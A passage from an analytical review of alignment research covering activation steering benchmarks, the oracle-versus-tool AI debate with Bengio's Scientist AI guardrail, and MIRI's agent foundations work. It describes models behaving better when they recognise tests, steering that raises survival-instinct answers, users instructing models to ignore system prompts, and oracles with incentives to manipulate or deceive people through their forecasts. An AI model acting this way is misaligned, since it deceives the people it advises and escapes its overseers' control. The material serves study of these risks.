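Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered text with a small classifier that recognised a topic or sentiment. As the language model wrote, they used the classifier's gradients to push the model's activations towards the desired attribute, which took a backward pass as well as a forward one. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a method that finds one vector per sentence by adjusting the vector to maximise the sentence's probability under a frozen GPT-2.

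Both methods required computing gradients for each new text or vector. Meanwhile, developers were training chat models to follow instructions, so users could control the text by asking. Steering probably remained a minority interest in these years more because prompting was easier than because of any failed experiment.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed the steering vector by subtraction instead of searching for it. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used the difference between the activations. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, GPT-2 XL mentioned weddings in over 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% without it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes a related method that uses probes to find a direction linked to true statements, then shifts selected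 attention components along it. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise, and steered behaviours that matter for alignment, such as sycophancy and accepting correction, rather than topics and sentiment.

Some of the baselines in this work were easy to beat. Turner and colleagues reported that steering cut the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112. Prompting raised the score to 0.200, a figure they took from an earlier study. The OPT models were trained to continue text, so they followed instructions poorly.

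Panickssery and colleagues used a harder test, because Llama 2 Chat had been trained to follow system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. For four of seven behaviours, the 13-billion-parameter version gave the multiple-choice answer showing the behaviour a higher probability with the vector than with a system prompt, and for the other three it gave a lower one. Using both produced a higher probability than either alone for five behaviours. The sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. With only 50 questions per behaviour, gaps that small could be noise, but the results already suggested that prompting was a serious competitor to steering.

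### Averages that hid failures

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues applied the Panickssery recipe to 40 sets of questions and two chat models. For each question, they measured how much the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour, at each of seven steering strengths, and took the slope. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering moved the model the wrong way.

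An average can easily hide the inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction. If steering moves 55% of inputs by +2 and 45% by −1, the mean effect is +0.65, and a chart of averages makes the method look effective.

Part of the cause was the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the behaviour was answer A and others when it was answer B, even though the team had balanced the examples so that each letter stood for the behaviour equally often. Those vectors had therefore encoded something besides the intended concept. Vectors usually kept working when the team changed the system or user prompt, though less well, and they transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. That is a drawback, because people mostly want steering for behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

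Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) objected to the multiple-choice format itself in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. Steered with a vector for accepting correction, Llama 2 7B Chat agreed to a change in its tone when it had to pick A or B, but when asked the same question without options, it said it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In another example, the steered model was equally likely to choose an immediate reward or a delayed one as its next word (39% each), so someone reading a single reply could have recorded either a success or a failure.

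They proposed measuring how steering changes the probability of written replies that do or don't show the behaviour. By this measure, the truthfulness method from 2023 worked, while the sycophancy vector had almost no effect. They concluded that the Panickssery method performs worse than Panickssery and colleagues had reported. However, they used 50 prompts per behaviour, one model and one steering strength, and GPT-4 wrote the replies, so Llama might never have produced them. Panickssery and colleagues had also tested steering on free text, with GPT-4 as the rater, and found that it worked.

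Neither critique rejected steering. Tan and colleagues called it no panacea and asked for more work, and later researchers have tried to predict and repair the failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works more reliably when the individual differences point in nearly the same direction as their average, which researchers can check before steering. In the hair example, the two differences have cosine similarities of 0.71 and 0.95 with v. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a different weakness. Plain addition ignores how strongly the model already shows the behaviour, so the same α can be too small for one prompt and too large for another.

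### AxBench and the prompting baseline

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, January 2025) compared steering with the methods developers use. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE features. Gemma had to answer an ordinary instruction while working a concept into the reply. For the prompting baseline, another model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.

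A language model gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The team also tested how well each method detected a concept in existing text.

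| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained on example replies) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference of means, the basis of most steering work since 2023, was the best detector but scored about a quarter as high as prompting at steering. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well but steered even worse, which fits the earlier evidence that models don't always use the information a probe can read. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

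The comparison was a fair test of steering as a way to make a chat model mention a topic, and its negative result was strong evidence against that use. It was much weaker evidence about steering for other purposes. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE labels were often shallow, which partly explains the poor SAE scores, and that their own ReFT-r1 had come close to prompting on the smaller model. They concluded that steering still had untapped potential.

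### Better vectors and better choices of item

Within months, the same group narrowed the gap by changing how they trained the vector. Earlier training only made replies containing the concept more probable. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which uses pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the first reply more probable relative to the second, and removing its direction does the reverse.

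An earlier method had also used pairs but kept the steered model close to the original. This constraint works against steering, because the original model would almost never write a reply that brings the Golden Gate Bridge into a programming question. At one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the earlier method scored 0.217, RePS 0.892 and prompting 1.075. A vector trained in the ordinary way scored 0.788 once the team varied the steering strength during training. ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630 at that layer, so more than half of RePS's improvement over it did not depend on the new objective.

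RePS vectors beat prompting at one of the two layers tested in the 2-billion-parameter model, but reached only 82 to 83% of prompting's score in the 9-billion model (at the better layer) and in the 12- and 27-billion models. Steering's score relative to prompting therefore fell between the two smallest models and then stayed about the same. The two largest models were tested on fewer concepts, so the comparison across sizes is rough.

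Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong SAE features. They found that some features respond to a concept in the input and others make the model write about it, but few do both. To tell them apart, they amplified a feature once on a neutral prompt and checked whether the words linked to it became more likely. After they dropped the features that failed this check, the average SAE score on the 9-billion-parameter model rose from the published 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31.

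These gains should be discounted somewhat. Arad and colleagues already got 0.293 and 0.387 when they reran the SAE test without dropping any features, so about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 did not come from their selection. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept. The filtered average therefore covers only the concepts that SAEs handle well, while the competing methods' averages cover all of them.

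*Steering LLMs?*, the partial rebuttal from 2026, has a similar limitation. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But prompting still scored higher than SAE steering, and it also did better with these labels than with the original ones, which suggests that the concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also thought AxBench had used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues had chosen it separately for each concept.

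The two studies still undermine the broad claim that SAE features can't steer, because they show that the published scores depended heavily on which features people chose and how they labelled them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by their statistical link to a behaviour is not the best approach, and that adding similar features could improve it.

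### Persona vectors and audits

By then some researchers had stopped trying to beat prompting and were using steering vectors to study and correct models. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which represent character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It automatically produces two contrasting groups of activations and takes the difference of their means, the same arithmetic as in 2023.

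The uses differ, however. If fine-tuning has accidentally changed a model's character, as in emergent misalignment, subtracting the vector afterwards may suppress the unwanted trait. Developers can also use the vector to monitor whether a trait is getting stronger, without changing the activations. Other researchers have built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait, and added them together to control several traits at once.

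Developers now also use steering in the audits they carry out before releasing a model. According to Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model often recognised test scenarios as tests, so its good behaviour in them might not have carried over to real use. Prompting could not have solved this problem. The auditors found directions in the model's activations linked to this recognition, suppressed them and reran the tests. In some cases the model then behaved worse.

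Telling the model that a test is a real situation would not have worked as well as steering, because a model that suspects a test has reason to doubt the message. But the steered result is hard to interpret, because the damage from steering may itself make the model behave worse. Auditors can check for this with random directions, the control that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT.

### Whether prompting is the wrong baseline

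Defenders of steering argue that prompting was the wrong baseline in AxBench. Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions, so prompting drew on its most heavily trained skill. Alignment researchers worry about models that might not do what the prompt says, and prompting is of little use with those models.

Some evidence suggests that activation steering can override an instruction, though not equally well for every behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B Chat a system prompt telling it to avoid a behaviour, then added the steering vector for that behaviour. The average probability of answers showing a survival instinct rose from 0.26 to 0.54, and the probability of answers showing hallucination rose from 0.47 to 0.68. For accepting correction, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.59. The test used only multiple-choice questions.

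Wu and colleagues tested the same thing in free text in their work on RePS. They used 20 rules, each naming something the model should not do, and had users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. Scores again run from 0 to 2, and a higher score means the model kept to the rule while still answering fluently and helpfully.

| Gemma model | System prompt before the user's message | RePS vector, better layer tested |
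|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| 9 billion | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| 12 billion | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| 27 billion | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The prompt got weaker as the models grew, probably because larger models were also better at following the user's instruction to ignore it. The vector held up much better. But its advantage depended on the layer, and at the other layer tested in the two smaller models it did slightly or clearly worse than the prompt. In a different attack, which fills the conversation with examples of broken rules, a system prompt placed after the user's message did about as well as the vector. Without an attack, prompting was better than the vector at every model size at keeping a concept out of the model's replies.

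The attack experiments also don't test the case that worries alignment researchers most, a model that hides its aims. Gemma broke the rule because it was too obedient to a user. Such a model might ignore the prompt for its own reasons, and the direction a researcher finds with honest examples might not be the one the model uses when it deceives.

Fine-tuning is another alternative to steering. It changes a model without relying on it to follow a prompt, and it beat every steering vector in AxBench. In the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, RePS vectors did better than both kinds of fine-tuning that Wu and colleagues tried, but they acknowledged that a more thorough search for settings might have helped fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to correct a model should therefore compare steering with both fine-tuning and prompting. They should also look at individual inputs, as Tan and colleagues did,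 because a correction that makes replies safer on average can still make many of them more dangerous.

Whether prompting scores higher than steering matters much less when the goal is to study a model. If amplifying an SAE feature makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence that the feature represents baseball, even if a prompt would have produced a better essay. Jørgensen and Hansen make this case, but they also describe steering as "controlled damage" and think this makes it less suitable for deployed products. Researchers now test for that damage directly, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents a suite of such tests.

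## Oracle AI, tool AI and rejection by argument

Alignment researchers set aside oracle AI because of arguments, not experiments. An *oracle* only answers questions, while a *tool* may also draw up plans or rank options but leaves people to act on them. An *agent* takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal. Building oracles or tools instead of agents is an old proposal for keeping very capable systems safe. The researchers who rejected it were reasoning about systems nobody had yet built, so the only way to check their verdict is to examine its premises.

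### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donating to the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue a *utility function*, a formula that scores states of the world, and would be powerful enough to reshape the world to raise its score. It therefore wanted to learn how to write a "Friendly" function, one compatible with human wishes. Karnofsky thought that running such a machine would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the function. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, but reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

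Karnofsky's alternative resembled Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose to build a tool.

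Karnofsky thought the existing discussion of oracles had missed the option of a tool AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties. Karnofsky objected that the paper assumed an oracle would have a drive of its own, like an agent trapped in a box. In his view a tool has no motives, so it might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to deceive anyone.

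Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. A tool could improve its own design for a set number of rounds and then stop. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. It could also help researchers work out what a Friendly utility function would look like, and let them test one before putting it into an agent.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the same year. He accepted that building a tool might turn out to be the right plan, but denied that it was the obvious one or that it would avoid the hard problems. He argued that "show the user the plan" is a simple instruction in English but not in code. A programmer would have to turn it into something like "choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts", which is already a goal about what happens in someone's mind.

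He also doubted that people could check a very capable tool's advice. The only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search through billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as predicted. Karnofsky answered that software developers had repeatedly solved this problem by designing good interfaces. His answer has since become harder to defend, because even the developers of language models can explain only some of the models' outputs, despite work such as circuit tracing.

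Yudkowsky's reply was therefore narrower than a rejection of tool AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, had read a draft of Karnofsky's essay and conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to the argument about tools. The fuller case against tool AI developed over several years and consists of two claims. One is that a capable tool would itself be dangerous, because good answers require planning and because answers influence people. The other is that even a safe tool would not protect anyone for long, because agents would outcompete it or somebody would turn it into an agent.

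### Whether good answers need planning

*Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, summarises Yudkowsky's informal argument that every oracle is a kind of agent. A system could believe a great many things, few of them correct. If it ends up with correct beliefs, some process must have selected them, and that process has a goal.

In 2012 he gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could beat such results would have to do original research and write its own software. It would choose what to try next and run programs to see the results, which is much like taking action.

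However, planning a calculation is different from wanting something to happen in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Suppose a system estimates the probability that a storm will flood a town, and 30% of such storms do. Trained with an ordinary accuracy score, it learns to answer 30%. If its designers count each flood twice in the score, it learns to answer 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. Both versions search for the answer that scores best, but the second also has a preference built into it.

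Hard questions do require a search, but the search need not involve aims about the world. Training might still produce such aims by accident, and no definition can rule that out. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to imitate human writing also learn to imitate people who have goals and who lie.

### Answers that change what they describe

A commenter in the 2012 discussion imagined a patient who asks the system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

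A system can behave like this without malice if its score counts the effects of its answers. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic, and they panic whenever a trusted system puts the risk above 50%. Published forecasts of 20% and 99% would both be accurate. A common score for forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. The 20% forecast averages 0.16 and the 99% forecast about 0.01. A system trained on this score would do best by forecasting 99% and causing the panic.

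In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that advice can be good without being designed to win acceptance. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of the patients who take it and 90% accept it, while treatment B cures 70% but is painful, so only half accept it. A system rewarded for cures among everyone it advises would get 54 cures per hundred patients by recommending A and 35 by recommending B. If it hid the pain and 90% accepted B, it would get 63, so it has an incentive to deceive patients. A system rewarded for predicting what happens to patients who take each treatment gains nothing from hiding the pain. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages, since customers may prefer an adviser who tells them what they like to hear.

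Another remedy is to ask about a world in which the answer has no effect. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a version of this in 2017, in which an oracle earns rewards only when nobody sees its answer. Bengio and colleagues would have the system make predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or cannot influence events. In the bank example, the only correct answer is then 20%. But the forecast may be wrong for the real world once someone publishes it, so people still have to work out how publishing it would change the outcome.

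### Agents as competitors

In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools are under constant pressure to become agents, for two reasons. Agents are more useful, because they don't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. They should also become more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. It can decide which data to collect, which calculations deserve more time, and when to consult a database or run a program. A group that limited itself to tools would fall behind in both usefulness and intelligence.

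Yudkowsky had already pointed out that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

The time that human approval adds to a task depends on how often the system has to ask. Suppose a task takes 200 steps of three seconds each, or ten minutes of computing. If a person spends 30 seconds approving every step, the task takes an hour and 50 minutes. If the system asks about only one step in 20, the task takes 15 minutes. The first arrangement would lose most customers, but the second might not.

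Drexler rejects the assumption that highly capable AI has to be an agent. He describes general intelligence as a large collection of services, one of which is developing new services. Specialised systems could then speed up AI research without any single system improving itself, while people guided and monitored the process from outside its fastest loops. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that agents are "not central, they are products" in this picture. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for decisions that take weeks, because a day of human thought adds little delay. It is less convincing for programming or trading, where waiting for a person accounts for most of the delay.

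Drexler's model weakens the claim that advanced AI requires agents, but it doesn't show that people would avoid building them. He expects agents to exist as products and warns that powerful services could make dangerous agents easier to develop.

Karnofsky replied that the competition argument also counts against the institute's plan. A programmer who rushed out an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness that slowed the project down. He thought the right response was security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents. The competition premise is therefore a reason to doubt any safety method that slows its users down, and tool AI is the clearest case.

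### One step from tool to agent

In Karnofsky's own description, the tool and the agent differ only in their second step, so anyone with access to a tool can easily turn it into an agent by writing a program that reads its recommendation and carries it out.

People have since turned language models into agents with little extra work. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed. But if the input describes a goal, the model writes what a person with that goal would probably have written, and a short program can turn the text into actions. They expect that their own design could become an agent in the same way, if someone repeatedly asked it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, acted on the answer, and fed the results back in.

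An owner can limit this by refusing dangerous requests and restricting who has access. These controls are much weaker once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then run it on their own machines. The premise matters because one group's careful tool doesn't protect people from what others do with it or build without it. It doesn't imply that the tool would turn against its owner. Several early papers on containing AI, including *Thinking inside the box*, focused on whether containment would work, which can leave the impression that successful containment would be enough.

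### How the Scientist AI is supposed to work

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, revived the proposal in 2025 under the name *Scientist AI*. He and his colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, and claim that a system needs all three to cause the kind of loss of control they fear. Their design keeps the intelligence, tries to eliminate the goals, and limits the system's actions to giving probabilities. They say it resembles earlier work on oracles.

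The design has two parts. The *world model* proposes theories that would explain the available data and gives each one a weight:

weight of theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of theory in bits)

The first factor favours theories that fit the data, and the second favours short ones. The *inference machine* then answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

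Suppose an agent controlling a chemical plant wants to open a valve, and two theories explain the plant's records equally well. The first predicts a 0.1% chance of an accident. The second predicts a 90% chance but takes three more bits to write down, so it gets an eighth of the first theory's weight. The weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the averaged risk is about 10%. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would report 0.1%. With a 1% risk limit, the averaging system would block the action and the other would allow it.

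Bengio and colleagues call this kind of block a *guardrail*. They want to handle vague instructions similarly, by rejecting an action if it would be harmful under even one sufficiently plausible reading of the safety rules. They propose two other uses, helping human scientists and helping researchers design more capable AI safely.

The world model also separates whether somebody wrote a sentence from whether the sentence is true. A language model learns to predict the sentence, while the Scientist AI is meant to treat the writer's honesty and knowledge as hidden causes of the text and estimate the truth separately. If that worked, its answers would not reflect people's reasons for lying. The Scientist AI also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.

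Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. It would train largely on examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues claim that the training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power should bring the network closer to it, making the system both safer and more accurate. They acknowledge that researchers have tried these inference methods only on short theories about narrow subjects, using networks much smaller than today's leading models. AI systems that learn their own world model have also generally done worse than those given one, such as the rules of Go.

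A less ambitious short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to propose explanations of what might go wrong, and to use it as a guardrail while research on the full design continues. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to pursue this programme. The 2025 paper is a research plan with no results from a working Scientist AI, so the case for the design still rests on argument, as the case against tools did.

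Setting a limit is also harder than the valve example suggests. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, will almost certainly cause one. To keep the total risk to about 1%, the limit would have to be 0.001% per action. The guardrail would need to estimate very small probabilities accurately, and a limit that low could block many harmless actions.

### Which premises the design answers

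Bengio and colleagues address the planning premise fairly well. However extensively the system searches through theories, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose an answer for its effects. A real network will only approximate this, and the guarantee weakens wherever its errors are large or biased. Having the system predict what would happen in a world without it also removes most of the reward for manipulation, but this doesn't help when someone asks how people will react to its advice.

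The team accepts the premise that someone will add the missing step. It proposes using a second copy of the Scientist AI to estimate the risk of each question and answer and withhold dangerous answers. The team also says technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. A person who stole the system or built their own could leave out the second copy.

In reply to Gwern's point about learning, Bengio and colleagues argue that a non-agent system that knows how uncertain it is can work out which experiment would best separate two theories. People would still have to run the experiment. The design does little to address competition. Bengio and colleagues agree that rivalry between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only way out. They hope that coordination will be easier if countries can get many of the benefits of AI from a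 safer design, but nothing in the design gives a single company a reason to choose it over an agent.

The guardrail reduces this problem, because a company can keep its agent and add the Scientist AI as a check. But Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it watches. A company would therefore have to develop a second system as good as its best product, run both, and accept some delay and some wrongly blocked actions. Cheaper monitors, such as the probes Google uses, would be tempting even if they missed more.

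The spread of agents since 2024 is good evidence for the premises about competition and the missing step. Developers took language models that mostly answered questions, trained them to use software, and sold them as agents because customers wanted the work done for them. The years before that weakened the planning premise, because language models became broadly capable while showing little tendency to pursue goals of their own, which critics of tool AI had not expected. Supporters of tool AI also hadn't foreseen how general a single system could become, and these systems were far less transparent than Google Maps.

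The early verdict against tools as a replacement for agents has held up. It was premature where people took it as a reason not to study non-agentic systems at all, because competition and conversion affect what people will build but don't count against using a tool to check an agent. Karnofsky had already suggested in 2012 that tools could help make agents safe. A trustworthy check becomes more valuable as companies deploy more agents. Experiments are needed to show whether the Scientist AI can provide one, and the natural baseline is an ordinary language model that reviews the same actions with the same computing budget.

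## Agent foundations and stopping for lack of time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose plans Karnofsky criticised in 2012, spent much of the following decade on mathematics meant to make very capable agents safe. In 2024 it parted with the team doing this work because MIRI's leaders thought significant results would come too late. No experiment had failed, and the leaders did not claim to have found a flaw in the mathematics.

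### An agent inside its own world

MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014 and renamed it "Agent Foundations" in 2016. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how an agent should reason and choose when it is part of the world it reasons about. Most existing theory puts the agent outside that world. A chess program, for example, considers a board that doesn't contain the program. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, learns about any environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. But it only exchanges inputs and outputs with that environment, so the theory can't represent an action damaging the machine AIXI runs on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two MIRI researchers, later wrote an introduction to these problems, *Embedded Agency* (2019).

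One problem is how to compare actions. Suppose an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and concludes that defecting always scores more, so both defect and get 1 point. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice, so the only possible scores are 3 and 1. A good theory would have to account for this, and also cover cases where the opponent runs a slightly different program or matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

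Another problem arises when an agent designs a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The natural argument for that trust, that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound, leads to a contradiction in formal logic. The agenda also covered agents that allow people to correct them or shut them down, and ways for an agent to learn what people value.

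Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why they wanted theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer can use the description to see what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. They accepted that engineers often build things before the theory exists, but argued that some of the theory must come first when mistakes could kill people.

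### What logical induction delivers

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so such a reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should give 7 a probability of about 10%.

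*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day a slow process adds newly proven theorems to a list, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader's possible gains and losses come from valuing its shares in every way that the theorems listed so far allow. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit it using a strategy whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

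Many properties of good reasoning follow from the condition that no trader can exploit a logical inductor. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60. After 100 swings it would have made $20 without ever risking more than 40 cents. Since no trader can exploit the inductor this way, the price of every statement must eventually settle.

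The digits of π work in a similar way. Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 5 cents for later and later digits. A trader who buys 1,000 of these shares spends $50 and gets back about $100, because about 100 of them pay out $1 each. The trader has to limit how many unsettled shares it holds at once, so that a bad run can't ruin it, but it can repeat the trade forever. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided no efficient method can predict the digits.

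Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. For any trader whose orders change smoothly with prices, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Each day, their algorithm adds more traders to a single "supertrader" and sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit.

The paper lists 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a theory of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. The algorithm lacks three of the properties: it doesn't become certain of a general law as it sees more and more confirming cases, it isn't efficient enough to use, and it can't choose which questions are worth thinking about for a decision. It's unclear whether it has the remaining two.

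Most of the guarantees also apply only in the long run, and the paper gives poor bounds on how long that takes. The market would still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

MIRI did not regard this as a failure. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction and weren't supposed to. A few years earlier, nobody could write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, and logical induction provided one. Soares called this kind of progress "deconfusion". It is hard for outsiders to measure, and he admitted that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

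### How MIRI changed course

MIRI began dividing its effort long before it gave up on agent foundations. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and planned to spend about half its time on each. In 2017 it began exploring new research directions while continuing with agent foundations.

Soares described the new directions in November 2018. The researchers were writing software to test their ideas and looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Experienced engineers could contribute to this work, while agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private by default, partly because they might help others build more capable AI.

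Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had also lost hope because the work was moving too slowly for a field "working under a deadline". Some staff still hoped to rescue it.

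This admission concerned the work that began in 2017, not agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of many ways to divide up a situation. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering.

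Outsiders can't easily judge whether MIRI gave up on the 2017 project too early, because MIRI kept most of the technical details private. Other groups also can't repair the unpublished methods or learn from them which approaches to avoid.

By January 2024 the doubts had spread to technical alignment research in general. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and public communication its main priorities and aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The launches of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic, while politicians and the public had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI repeated that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving the problem "in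 time".

In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become more pessimistic about the work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) said MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He still had no funding more than a month later.

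### Too slow, too hard or ill-posed

A verdict that research is too slow depends on a forecast of how soon developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. The mean forecast was 14.6 years, and one researcher forecast 52.

Suppose there is an even chance that AGI arrives within nine years, and the chance of its arriving in any one year, if it hasn't already, stays constant. The probability that a research programme needing T more years finishes first is then

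P(finished in time) = 2^(−T/9)

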